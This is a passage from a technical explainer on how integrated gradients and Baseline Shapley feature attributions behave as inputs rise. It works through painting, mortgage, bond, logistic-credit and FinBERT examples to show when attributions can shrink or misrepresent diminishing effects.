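IG₁ = x₁x₂² / (x₁ + x₂)²

By the same reasoning, IG₂ = x₁²x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)², and the two attributions add up to the output. BShap gives each feature half of the output, because the output is 0 whenever either feature is at its baseline.

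The table keeps x₂ at 1 and raises only x₁:

| x₁ | Output | IG₁ | IG₂ | BShap for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.375 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

When x₁ increases from 1 to 9, the output rises by 0.4. The attribution for x₁ falls by 0.16, and the attribution for x₂ rises by 0.56 even though x₂ has not changed. In the painting example, the job takes 24 minutes longer because the first person now needs nine hours instead of one, yet IG attributes less of the total time to that person.

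The sign is still correct, since 0.09 is positive, but the size of the attribution no longer indicates how large the feature is. IG gives x₁ an attribution of 0.1875 both when x₁ is 1/3 and when it is 3, although the output is three times as high when x₁ is 3.

The turning point follows from the derivative of the attribution:

∂IG₁/∂x₁ = x₂²(x₂ − x₁) / (x₁ + x₂)³

This is positive while x₁ is smaller than x₂ and negative once it is larger. As x₁ grows without limit, the output approaches x₂ and IG₁ approaches zero. The ranking of the features reverses when x₁ overtakes x₂, because the smaller feature gets the larger attribution. If a lender used such a model and listed its reasons in order of attribution, a feature could move down the list because its value had increased.

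Numerical error cannot explain the fall. The gradient is the same at every point on the line after the baseline, so even a one-step approximation using only the gradient at the input gives the exact attributions.

### A small change that removes the whole attribution

In the second example, the attribution falls all at once. Suppose a mortgage lender lends the smaller of two limits, one based on the borrower's income and the other on the value of the house. In units of $100,000, the loan is min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the income limit and x₂ is the house limit. The baseline is again (0, 0), and the house limit stays at 1.

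| x₁ | Output | IG₁ | IG₂ | BShap for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.495 |
| 1.01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

IG attributes the whole loan to the smaller limit, which is the income limit when income allows $90,000 and the house limit when income allows $110,000. Raising the income limit by that $20,000 raises the loan by $10,000 but lowers the attribution for income from $90,000 to zero. Zero is the lowest attribution income could get, because IG never gives a negative attribution to a monotone feature above its baseline.

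The fall happens entirely at x₁ = 1, where IG jumps. The model is continuous, and changing x₁ by 0.02 changes the output by at most 0.02. But two borrowers whose income limits are $99,900 and $100,100 would get opposite explanations for loans that differ by $100. If a borrower's two limits are equal, the line runs along the crease and IG is undefined.

Lundstrom and colleagues studied how sensitive IG is to small changes in the input. They showed that if a model contains ReLU or max functions, IG may fail to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that no fixed limit applies to how fast the attributions can change. The minimum is a severe case, because its attributions are not even continuous. They also proved that a limit does exist if the gradient itself changes at a limited rate. Let M be the largest size of ∂f/∂xᵢ, let L be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, and let w be the width of feature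 i's range. Then IGᵢ changes at most

M + wL/2

times as fast as the input does.

The two terms correspond to the two factors in IG. If the input moves by a small distance d, the feature's difference from the baseline changes by at most d, and multiplying this by an average gradient of at most M gives Md. The line from the baseline to the input also moves, by 0 at the baseline and d at the input, so by d/2 on average. The average gradient therefore changes by at most Ld/2, and multiplying this by a feature difference of at most w gives wLd/2.

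This bound limits how quickly an attribution can fall, but it does not prevent the fall. One can see this by smoothing the minimum. Consider the function

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁⁻ᵖ + x₂⁻ᵖ)^(−1/p)

for positive features, with the output again set to 0 at the baseline. With p = 1 this is the painting example, and as p grows it approaches min(x₁, x₂). For every p, the function is smooth and monotone when both features are positive. With p = 20 and x₂ = 1, raising x₁ from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the output from 0.895 to 0.993, while IG₁ falls from 0.798 to 0.129. Smoothing the crease has replaced the jump with a steep slope, and most of the attribution still disappears.

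### A misprint about the minimum

The February 2020 preprint of Sundararajan and Najmi's paper gives different BShap values for this example. For min(x₁, x₂) at (5, 1) with a zero baseline, it reports attributions of 2.5 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂. These values are inconsistent with the paper's own definition of BShap, which gives each feature 0.5, as it does at (1, 3).

The printed values add up to 1, as completeness requires. You get them by leaving a feature out of the minimum until it is switched on, instead of setting it to its baseline of 0. Switching x₁ on first would then raise the output to 5, and switching x₂ on afterwards would lower it by 4. The mistake matters here because if −1.5 were correct, BShap would give a negative attribution to a feature above its baseline in a monotone model, which would violate both of the axioms in this section.

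### An interest rate that does more damage and gets less blame

Smooth functions can cause trouble too. The third example, which comes from ordinary finance, is smooth everywhere, whereas the minimum has a crease and the painting function has no well-defined gradient at its baseline. *Attribution Methods in Asset Pricing* (Chen and Gao, 2024) examines whether attributions reflect the risks in financial models. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, whose portfolio was extremely sensitive to interest rates, partly motivated the paper.

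Their example is a zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment c after T years and pays no interest before then. If the interest rate is r, compounded continuously, the bond's price today is

B = c × e^(−rT)

A higher rate always lowers the price, so the axioms apply in reverse. The rate's attribution should be negative and should never become less negative as the rate rises.

Chen and Gao start both the rate and the payment at zero. The formula they report corresponds to keeping the maturity T fixed. At a fraction t of the way along the line, the rate is tr, the payment is tc, and the price changes with the rate at −T × tc × e^(−trT). Integrating this from t = 0 to t = 1 and multiplying by r gives

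IG for the rate = −c × [1 − (1 + rT)e^(−rT)] / (rT)

A similar calculation for the payment gives

IG for the payment = c × [1 − e^(−rT)] / (rT)

The two add up to the price, since the price at the baseline is zero.

The rate's attribution depends on r and T only through their product. Chen and Gao look at the two extremes. When rT is small, the attribution is close to −c × rT/2, so doubling the rate doubles its attribution, as expected. When rT is large, the attribution is close to −c/(rT), so doubling the rate halves it. In between, the attribution's magnitude peaks where e^(rT) = 1 + rT + (rT)², at rT ≈ 1.79. The attribution there is about −0.298c, and any further rise in the rate moves it closer to zero.

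For a bond that pays $10,000 in 30 years, the figures are:

| Interest rate | Price | IG, rate | IG, payment | BShap, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $4,066 | −$2,528 | $6,594 | −$2,967 |
| 6% | $1,653 | −$2,984 | $4,637 | −$4,174 |
| 12% | $273 | −$2,429 | $2,702 | −$4,863 |

When the rate doubles from 6% to 12%, the bond loses more than four fifths of its value. Yet the loss that IG attributes to the rate shrinks from $2,984 to $2,429, less than at 3%. The price falls by $1,380, but the rate's attribution moves in the wrong direction by $555, so the payment's attribution has to fall by $1,935, even though the bond still promises the same $10,000. An investor who compared the two explanations without looking at the prices could conclude that the higher rate reduces the bond's value by less.

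BShap's attribution for the rate is −c × [1 − e^(−rT)] / 2, which always grows in size as the rate rises. Switching the rate before the payment has no effect, because a bond that pays nothing is worth nothing at any rate. If the rate switches after the payment, it accounts for the whole fall from c to the final price.

The attribution starts to shrink at a lower interest rate for bonds with longer maturities. For a bond maturing in T years, the threshold is about 1.79/T, which is just under 6% for 30 years, about 18% for 10 years and 36% for 5 years. Chen and Gao describe this as a problem for long-term bonds at very high interest rates, and mention the high inflation in the United States during the 1980s. They still think the violation of demand monotonicity may be one of IG's "greatest weaknesses", although Chen had argued a year earlier that the axiom may be unnecessary in some cases.

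The example also depends on an unusual baseline, a bond that pays nothing. An investor who wants to know how interest rates have affected a bond would more naturally compare it with the same bond at a rate of zero. Then the rate is the only feature that differs from the baseline, so by completeness IG attributes the whole fall in price to it. For the 30-year bond, the fall is $8,347 at 6% and $9,727 at 12%, so the attribution grows with the rate, as demand monotonicity requires.

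## Why does the attribution shrink, and when can it not?

Raising a feature increases its difference from the baseline, but it also moves the line along which IG averages the gradient, and the average on the new line may be lower. The attribution is the difference times the average gradient, so it shrinks if the average gradient falls by a larger factor than the difference grows.

The painting function x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂) shows both effects. When x₁ goes from 1 to 3 and x₂ stays at 1, x₁'s difference from the baseline triples, but the average gradient with respect to x₁ falls from 1/4 to 1/16, so the attribution to x₁ drops from 0.25 to 0.1875.

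### The line tilts

The old line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the new one from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so they share only the baseline. At every fraction t of the way along, x₂ is the same on both lines, but x₁ is three times as large on the new one. Halfway along, for example, the features are (1.5, 0.5) instead of (0.5, 0.5). In the painting example, the first person now takes three times as long as the second all along the new line. The second person does most of the painting, so slowing the first one further makes little difference.

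BShap avoids this problem because, as Chen puts it, the new path covers the old path. Raising x₁ from 1 to 3 lengthens the step on which x₁ switches, but the first part of that step, from 0 to 1, stays the same.

One could extend IG's path similarly, by keeping the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and adding a horizontal stretch to (3, 1). Only x₁ changes on that stretch, so x₁ would receive the whole 0.25 increase in output on top of the 0.25 it already had, for a total of 0.5. The straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) gives it 0.1875.

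The difference of 0.3125 comes from the interaction between the two features. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) uses Stokes' theorem to compare attributions along different paths. For a smooth model with two features, the attributions along two paths differ by the integral of the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, over the area between the paths. This derivative measures how fast the gradient for x₁ changes as x₂ rises. For the painting function it equals 2x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)³, and its integral over the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1) is exactly 0.3125.

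The new attribution for x₁ is therefore the old attribution, plus the increase in output, minus the interaction over the triangle:

0.25 + 0.25 − 0.3125 = 0.1875

The attribution for x₂ rises by the same 0.3125, from 0.25 to 0.5625. With two features, the attribution for the feature that rises shrinks whenever the interaction over the triangle is larger than the increase in output.

### The rate of change

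The same reasoning works for any number of features if the increase is small. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, calculated the derivatives of IG attributions with respect to the features. They used these to measure interactions by applying IG to its own attributions, but the derivatives also show when demand monotonicity fails. The calculation assumes that the model's first and second derivatives are continuous, which is true of networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, but not of ReLU networks.

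If xᵢ rises by a small amount, the point at fraction t moves by t times that amount. The product rule then gives

∂IGᵢ/∂xᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dt + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ t × ∂²f/∂xᵢ² dt

The derivatives inside the integrals are evaluated at the point x' + t(x − x') on the line. The first term is the average gradient, which is never negative in a monotone model. The second term is negative if the feature is above its baseline and the model's slope mostly decreases as the feature rises. For the painting function at (3, 1), the first term is 0.0625 and the second is −0.09375, so the attribution for x₁ falls at a rate of 0.03125 per unit.

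A second version of the formula shows where the lost attribution goes. Let g(t) be the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at fraction t of the line. The product t × g(t) starts at 0 and ends at g(1), which is the gradient at the explained input. Integrating its derivative, g(t) + t × g'(t), therefore gives

∂f/∂xᵢ (x) = ∫₀¹ g(t) dt + ∫₀¹ t × g'(t) dt

By the chain rule, g'(t) is the sum of (xⱼ − x'ⱼ) × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ over all features j, including i itself. The part with j = i, together with the average gradient, is exactly the rate of change in the first formula. Moving the other parts to the opposite side gives

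∂IGᵢ/∂xᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ (x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (xⱼ − x'ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ t × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dt

Each term in the sum is the rate at which another feature's attribution changes when xᵢ rises. To check this, differentiate IGⱼ with respect to xᵢ. The factor xⱼ − x'ⱼ does not depend on xᵢ, so only the movement of the line matters:

∂IGⱼ/∂xᵢ = (xⱼ − x'ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ t × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dt

When feature i rises, the output rises at the rate given by the gradient at the explained input. Interactions also change the other features' attributions, and the attribution for feature i changes by the rise in output minus the total change in the others. If that total is larger than the rise in output, the attribution for feature i must fall.

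For the painting function, the gradient at the input is x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)² and the attribution for x₂ rises at the rate 2x₁x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)³. Subtracting the second from the first gives x₂²(x₂ − x₁)/(x₁ + x₂)³, the same derivative as before. With x₂ = 1, the rates per unit of x₁ are:

| x₁ | Output | IG₂ | IG₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | +0.5625 | +0.28125 | +0.28125 |
| 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.0625 | +0.09375 | −0.03125 |
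| 9 | +0.01 | +0.018 | −0.008 |

While x₁ is small, the output rises quickly enough for both attributions to grow. Once x₁ is larger than x₂, the attribution for x₂ grows faster than the output.

The corresponding formula for BShap, which *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) derives for three features, contains no second derivatives. The rate at which BShap's attribution for x₁ changes with x₁ is a weighted average of ∂f/∂x₁ at four points. At all four, x₁ has its input value, while x₂ and x₃ each have either their baseline or input value. The weight is 1/3 when both are at baseline, 1/3 when both are at their input values, and 1/6 for each of the other two points. In a monotone model none of these gradients is negative, so their average can't be negative.

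### Models in which the attribution cannot shrink

The formulas identify several kinds of monotone model for which IG satisfies demand monotonicity.

The simplest are additive models, which are sums of functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). All their mixed second derivatives are zero, so other features' attributions do not change when xᵢ rises. Ward and colleagues show that feature i in an additive model receives fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x'ᵢ) whatever the path. If fᵢ never falls, neither does this attribution, even if fᵢ flattens out. The same is true in any model if feature i is the only one that differs from its baseline, because every term in the sum then contains a factor of zero.

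Some interactions are harmless too. IG satisfies demand monotonicity wherever it agrees with BShap, and Ward and colleagues proved that the two agree for additive functions plus constant multiples of products of two features. In the product x₁x₂ with a zero baseline, for example, raising x₁ by one unit raises the output by x₂, and IG splits this increase equally between the attributions for x₁ and x₂.

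Chen and Gao proved that IG satisfies demand monotonicity for a feature if the model is rising and convex in that feature, meaning its slope never decreases as the feature rises. The result allows any kind of interaction between features. The proof compares the old and new lines at each fraction t. The new line has a larger value of the feature and the same values of the others, so by convexity the gradient for that feature is at least as large. The average gradient therefore doesn't fall, and the feature's change from the baseline grows, so their product, the attribution, can't fall.

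The paper's example is a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a stock at a fixed price. In the standard pricing formula, the option's value rises with the stock price, and each further dollar on the stock price adds at least as much as the one before. The stock price's attribution therefore can't shrink as the price rises further above its baseline. The bond in the earlier example doesn't meet the corresponding condition, because its price falls more and more slowly as the interest rate rises.

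The theorem depends on Chen and Gao's assumption that the features are at or above their baselines. Below the baseline, xᵢ − x'ᵢ is negative, which reverses the sign of the second term in the first formula. To guarantee the same result, the model then has to be concave in the feature, meaning its slope never increases. An analyst who compares today's stock price with a higher one from last month can't rely on the call option's convexity for this guarantee.

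Demand monotonicity also holds if raising one feature makes the others matter less. For example, the function 1 − e^(−(x₁ + x₂)) flattens as either feature rises. Its mixed second derivative is negative, so with a zero baseline, raising x₁ lowers the attribution for x₂. Moving from (1, 1) to (9, 1) raises the output from 0.865 to almost 1. The attribution for x₁ rises from 0.432 to 0.900, more than three times the increase in the output, while the attribution for x₂ falls from 0.432 to 0.100.

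For a smooth monotone model and a feature above its baseline, the attribution can therefore shrink only if the model flattens as the feature rises, on at least part of the line, and interactions increase the other features' total attribution. The risk is greatest where the model is nearly flat at the explained input. The output then hardly rises, so almost any increase in the other features' total attribution must lower the attribution for the feature that rose.

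### Logistic regression on the probability scale

These conditions can occur in a model as simple as logistic regression, which uses the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to convert a weighted sum of features, a score z called the log-odds, into a probability. The score is additive, but the probability flattens as it approaches 0 or 1, so the effect of one feature on the probability depends on the others.

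A hypothetical model predicts the probability of default as σ(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ measures missed payments and x₂ measures savings. The baseline is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5, and x₂ is 5 in every input being explained.

| x₁ | Probability | IG₁ | IG₂ | BShap for x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.250 | −1.250 | 0.493 |
| 10 | 0.9933 | 0.987 | −0.493 | 0.743 |
| 15 | 0.99995 | 0.750 | −0.250 | 0.747 |

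When x₁ rises from 10 to 15, the probability of default rises slightly, but the attribution for missed payments falls by almost a quarter. The attribution also falls at probabilities further from 1. Between x₁ = 5 and x₁ = 10, the probability almost doubles, but the attribution drops by 0.263. The attribution peaks at about 1.39 when x₁ is near 6.1, then declines towards 0.5.

On the line from the baseline to the input, the gradients for x₁ and x₂ have the same size and opposite signs, so IG divides the change in probability in proportion to each feature's contribution to the score. At x₁ = 10, the contributions are 10 and −5, for a total of 5. Missed payments get 10/5, or 200%, of the change in probability, and savings get −100%. At x₁ = 15, the contributions are 15 and −5, so the percentages are 150% and −50%. The change in probability grows only from 0.4933 to 0.49995, which is too little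 to offset the smaller percentage for missed payments.

The second formula gives the same result. At x₁ = 10, the probability rises at a rate of about 0.007 per unit of missed payments. The attribution for savings becomes less negative, rising at a rate of 0.092, so the attribution for missed payments has to fall at a rate of 0.085.

A similar rule holds for logistic regression with any number of features. Suppose a feature raises the score relative to the baseline. If the other features together also raise the score or leave it unchanged, neither the feature's percentage nor its attribution falls as its value rises. If the others together lower the score, the feature's percentage is above 100% once the total score exceeds the baseline's, and it shrinks towards 100% as the feature rises. Eventually the probability is so close to 1 that the attribution must fall. This case can easily arise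 in credit models, which usually contain features that work in opposite directions, such as missed payments and income.

Applying IG to the log-odds, x₁ − x₂, instead of the probability removes the failure. The log-odds are additive here, so the attribution for missed payments rises from 10 to 15 and the attribution for savings stays at −5. A neural network's log-odds usually contain interactions between features, so changing the scale does not guarantee demand monotonicity for neural networks.

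### Groups of features

Chen and colleagues give a logistic example with grouped features. x₁ is the number of missed payments on past-due loans, x₂ is the amount owed on them, and x₃ is an external credit score. The model is σ(−10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃), with a baseline of zero. They add the attributions for x₁ and x₂ to get one attribution for past-due information. When x₁ rises from 2 to 4 and the other two features stay at 2, IG's attribution for the group falls from 2.00 to 1.50, the kind of result they call "absurd".

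In this example, the attribution for x₁ stays at about 1.00, but the attribution for x₂ drops from 1.00 to 0.50, so the group's total falls from 2.00 to 1.50. The attribution for the credit score rises from −1.00 to −0.50. If the lender recorded the sum x₁ + x₂ as a single feature, that feature's IG attribution would also fall from 2.00 to 1.50, which would directly violate demand monotonicity.

BShap has the same problem for groups. Its total for the two past-due features falls from 1.33 to about 1.17. Demand monotonicity applies only to the feature that was raised, x₁, whose attribution rises from 0.67 to 0.83. The attribution for x₂ falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Chen and colleagues recommend a version of BShap that switches the whole group at once, which gives the group about 1.00 in both cases.

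### Networks with creases

A ReLU network is made of linear pieces that meet at creases. As Janizek and colleagues point out, second derivatives are zero within the pieces, so a method based on them detects no interactions. Someone who put these zeros into the second formula would conclude that the attribution changes at the same rate as the output and that demand monotonicity always holds.

We can see the error by replacing the sigmoid in the logistic example with a crude substitute, x₁ − x₂ clipped to the range from −1 to 1. A small ReLU network can compute this function exactly. At (10, 5) and (15, 5) the output is 1 and the gradient is zero, so by the formula, the attribution for x₁ should not change between these inputs. In fact, it falls from 2 to 1.5, because the gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 only until the output reaches 1, which happens 1/5 of the way along the path to (10, 5)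 but 1/10 of the way along the path to (15, 5).

The interaction is real, but all of it lies on the crease, where the second derivative does not exist. Janizek and colleagues deal with this by replacing ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth function of almost the same shape, without retraining the network. SoftPlus turns each crease into a narrow bend with large second derivatives. As the bend sharpens, the second derivatives grow while the bend covers less of the line, so their integral does not vanish. In the example, the subtracted term at (10, 5) approaches 0.2, the rate at which the attribution for x₁ falls.

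## Does integrated gradients reflect diminishing and increasing marginal effects?

A feature has a diminishing marginal effect if each further unit raises the output by no more than the unit before. For example, *Generalized Gloves of Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022) fits a model of default to the records of 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan. One feature measures how many months late the client's latest payment was. The first month of delay raises the predicted risk sharply, while a fourth or fifth adds little.

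This kind of flattening is one condition under which an IG attribution can shrink. Whether the attributions also show the reader that the effect is diminishing depends on what counts as showing it, and IG satisfies one published definition and violates another.

All the definitions start from a property of the model, which developers need to check. *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (2016) reports the predicted probability that a borrower who is up to date will fall 30 days behind. With the other features at their averages, this probability is under 0.5% for a borrower with no such delinquency in the past year, about 4% after one, 7% after two and 12% after three. The second delinquency adds 3 percentage points and the third adds 5, so the effect on the probability does not always diminish. On the log-odds scale, the first delinquency adds at least 2.1, and the second and third add about 0.6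 each. The pattern of marginal effects therefore depends on which output one explains.

Developers can build flexible models that are guaranteed to have diminishing or accelerating returns in chosen features. *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization* (Gupta, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) shows how to construct them.

### Attribution per unit of change

Chen and Gao say that a model has a diminishing marginal effect in feature i if it is rising and concave in that feature: ∂f/∂xᵢ is never negative and ∂²f/∂xᵢ² is never positive. Their axiom then compares two values of the feature, a and b, with x'ᵢ < a ≤ b and everything else fixed. It requires

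Aᵢ(b) / (b − x'ᵢ) ≤ Aᵢ(a) / (a − x'ᵢ)

The attribution per unit of change must not rise as the change grows. If three missed payments receive an attribution of 0.3, or 0.1 each, six can receive at most 0.6.

IG satisfies this axiom. Its attribution per unit is the average gradient, so the argument for demand monotonicity in convex models applies here with the inequality on the gradient reversed. At every fraction t, feature i is at least as large on the line to b as on the line to a. In a concave model, the gradient is therefore no larger on the line to b, and neither is its average.

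Unlike the demand monotonicity guarantee, this proof doesn't require the model to be increasing, and it also holds for feature values below the baseline. If the model is concave in a feature, raising that feature never raises the average gradient.

BShap satisfies the axiom for a slightly different reason. Suppose feature i switches from its baseline value while the other features stay fixed. The change in output divided by the change in the feature is the slope of a straight line between two points on the model's curve, one of which is always at the baseline value. If the curve is concave, moving the other point to the right never increases the slope, and BShap averages such slopes.

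For a model that is increasing and convex, Chen and Gao reverse the inequality, so the attribution per unit must not fall. The same proof with the signs reversed shows that IG satisfies this. For example, if the model is (x₁ + x₂)³ with a zero baseline and x₂ = 1, increasing x₁ from 1 to 2 raises its IG attribution from 4 to 18, or from 4 to 9 per unit.

A third version covers models that fall more and more slowly, such as the price of a zero-coupon bond as interest rates rise. Investors call this property convexity and usually welcome it, because it softens the losses from large rate increases. Here the attribution per unit is negative and must not become more negative. For the 30-year bond that pays $10,000, with a baseline of zero for both the rate and the payment, the attributions for the rate are:

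| Interest rate | IG | IG per percentage point | BShap per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −$2,528 | −$843 | −$989 |
| 6% | −$2,984 | −$497 | −$696 |
| 12% | −$2,429 | −$202 | −$405 |

Both methods satisfy the axiom, even though IG's total attribution shrinks between 6% and 12%. The axiom limits only how large the later attribution can be, so even an attribution that fell to zero would satisfy it. In the mortgage example, the attribution per unit of income limit drops from 1 to 0 once income is no longer the constraint, which also counts as a diminishing effect. The falling average gradient lets IG satisfy the per-unit axiom and also allows its total attribution to shrink.

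Chen and Gao also looked for these patterns in neural networks they had trained on about 124,000 records of option prices from 2008. They varied the stock price (here, the level of an index) from 1,300 to 1,500 and kept the other features fixed. In theory, as the stock price rises, the value of a call option rises faster and faster, while the value of a put option, which gives the right to sell at a fixed price, falls more and more slowly. The IG and BShap attributions both followed these patterns. This result depended partly on the networks, since the axioms do not guarantee these patterns if a network has not learned the right shape.

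### Steps between words

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, needed a different definition because they study text. The change from "stable" to "strong" is not a number they can divide by, so they compare gains in attribution instead.

Suppose a feature moves in two steps, from its baseline value to a middle value and then to a high value. The model has a diminishing marginal effect if, whatever the other features are, both steps raise the output or leave it unchanged, and the second step adds no more than the first. The axiom requires the attributions to behave the same way:

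0 ≤ A(high) − A(middle) ≤ A(middle) − A(baseline)

BShap satisfies this axiom. When the feature moves from the middle to the high value, its BShap attribution changes by a weighted average of the changes in output across different settings of the other features. Each of these output changes lies between zero and the corresponding change when the feature moves from the low to the middle value, so the second change in attribution lies between zero and the first.

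Chen and Guo illustrate the axiom with FinBERT, a language model tuned to classify the tone of financial text. They score a sentence by subtracting the probability that its tone is negative from the probability that it is positive. Their baseline is a neutral sentence about a company reporting its financial statement for the year, which scores about −0.04. They compare it with sentences reporting "strong" or "stable" earnings for the quarter:

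| Adjective | Score | BShap, adjective | BShap, "earnings" | BShap, "for this quarter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stable" | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| "strong" | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

Going from the baseline, which has no adjective, to "stable" gains 0.57, and going from "stable" to "strong" gains another 0.38. (Chen and Guo give 0.37 because they use 0.94 for "strong" in this calculation.) The second gain is positive and smaller than the first, as the axiom requires.

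The score rises by only 0.07 in the second step, but the adjective's attribution rises by much more because that of "earnings" falls by 0.29. Chen and Guo explain that "stable" is vague and leaves the tone close to neutral unless "earnings" follows, whereas "strong" is clearly positive. This also makes the example a weaker test of the axiom, which requires the model to show diminishing effects whatever the other words are. In a sentence without "earnings", the step from nothing to "stable" may well be the smaller of the two.

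Chen and Guo chose BShap over IG because IG needs derivatives, and words do not vary continuously. One can apply IG to a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, but they warn that embeddings may not preserve the relations between words. "Strong" is more positive than "stable", but the straight line from the baseline to the embedding of "strong" need not pass near "stable". The points on the line may not correspond to any word. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes a variant that addresses this by following a bent path. The variant still satisfies completeness, but it takes a lot of computation because the software has to search for nearby words.

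In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) found a practical problem with the straight-line path in the language model LLaMA-3.2. When they used a baseline in which every embedding was zero, the gradients near it were large and fell mostly on the earliest words. These gradients dominated the integral and obscured the word that mattered most to the meaning. However, they measured each word's attribution by the length of its attribution vector. The more usual method sums the vector's entries, which lets positive and negative values cancel, so the distortion might look different.

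The choice of baseline may also help. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) starts the path from a mask token, which its model learned during training to treat as a missing word. However, masking words during training exposes a model only to the two ends of the path, not to the mixtures of mask and word in between.

### The same test with numbers

Chen and Guo's axiom also makes sense for numerical features, and there one can work out which parts of it IG satisfies.

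The lower limit requires the second gain to be at least zero. This is demand monotonicity applied to the second step, and IG can violate it. With the signs reversed, IG violates it for the bond when the rate rises from zero to 6% and then to 12%.

The upper limit is safer. Suppose the two steps have the same length d, so that the middle value is d above the baseline and the high value is 2d above it. If the model is concave in the feature throughout, the per-unit result gives

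A(high) / 2d ≤ A(middle) / d

Multiplying both sides by 2d gives A(high) ≤ 2 × A(middle), so the second gain, A(high) − A(middle), is at most A(middle). A(middle) is the first gain because the attribution at the baseline is zero. The same bound holds if the second step is shorter than the first, but the per-unit result no longer guarantees it if the second step is longer.

The model has to be concave throughout because IG uses the gradient at every point on the path from the baseline to the input, while Chen and Guo's condition compares the output at only three values of the feature.

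For increasing effects, Chen and Guo require the first gain to be at least zero and the second to be at least as large as the first. IG satisfies both requirements when the steps are equal and the model is rising and convex throughout. The first gain is not negative because IG attributions have the correct sign, and the second is at least as large because the per-unit result gives A(high) ≥ 2 × A(middle). In the cube example, the two gains are 4 and 14.

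### The shape of the whole curve

Both axioms are defined relative to the baseline. Neither requires a plot of a feature's attribution against its value to bend the same way as the model, though someone who makes this plot will probably look at the whole curve and may expect it to.

The painting function x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), with x₂ = 1 and a zero baseline, is concave in x₁ everywhere. Its IG attribution for x₁ is x₁/(1 + x₁)²:

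| x₁ | Output | Change in output | IG₁ | Change in IG₁ | IG₁ per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | +0.500 | 0.250 | +0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.667 | +0.167 | 0.222 | −0.028 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.750 | +0.083 | 0.188 | −0.035 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.800 | +0.050 | 0.160 | −0.028 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.833 | +0.033 | 0.139 | −0.021 | 0.028 |

The last column falls at every step, as Chen and Gao's axiom requires. The second step already breaks Chen and Guo's lower limit, because the attribution falls by 0.028. After x₁ = 2, the attribution keeps falling but does so more and more slowly. The second derivative confirms this:

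∂²IG₁/∂x₁² = 2(x₁ − 2) / (1 + x₁)⁴

This is negative below x₁ = 2 and positive above it, so the attribution is convex beyond 2. The bond's price has the same falling, convex shape as the interest rate rises. A reader who saw only the part of the plot above x₁ = 2 could conclude that x₁ lowers the output at a diminishing rate, when x₁ actually raises it, also at a diminishing rate.

For any smooth model, differentiating the IG formula twice gives

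∂²IGᵢ/∂xᵢ² = 2 × ∫₀¹ t × ∂²f/∂xᵢ² dt + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ t² × ∂³f/∂xᵢ³ dt

Concavity makes the first term zero or negative but does not restrict the third derivative in the second term. In the painting example at x₁ = 4, the first term is −0.0320 and the second is +0.0384, so the total is positive.

The opposite error can occur in convex models. The function ln(1 + e^(x₁ − x₂)) is increasing and convex in x₁. With x₂ = 5 and a zero baseline, raising x₁ from 14 to 15 adds 1.038 to its IG attribution, but raising it from 15 to 16 adds only 1.031.

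When a model is concave in a feature xᵢ, BShap's attribution to that feature is also concave in xᵢ, and the same holds for convexity. This is because, as xᵢ varies, the attribution is a weighted average of model outputs minus a constant, and averaging preserves both concavity and convexity. IG also preserves the shape of the curve in additive models, where a feature's attribution is exactly its own effect on the output. Chen and Ye's Taiwan model is additive on the log-odds scale, so on that scale IG would exactly reproduce the diminishing marginal effect of late payments.

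| Definition | IG | BShap |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing effect: attribution per unit never rises | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Increasing effect: attribution per unit never falls | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Falling convex model: loss per unit never grows | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Diminishing effect: second gain is at least zero | Violates | Satisfies |
| Diminishing effect: second gain is no larger than the first | Satisfies for equal steps if the model is concave throughout | Satisfies |
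| Increasing effect: first gain is at least zero and second is at least as large | Satisfies for equal steps if the model is convex throughout | Satisfies |
| Attribution curve bends the same way as the model | Violates | Satisfies |

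## Does integrated gradients rank models and features by the strength of their effect?

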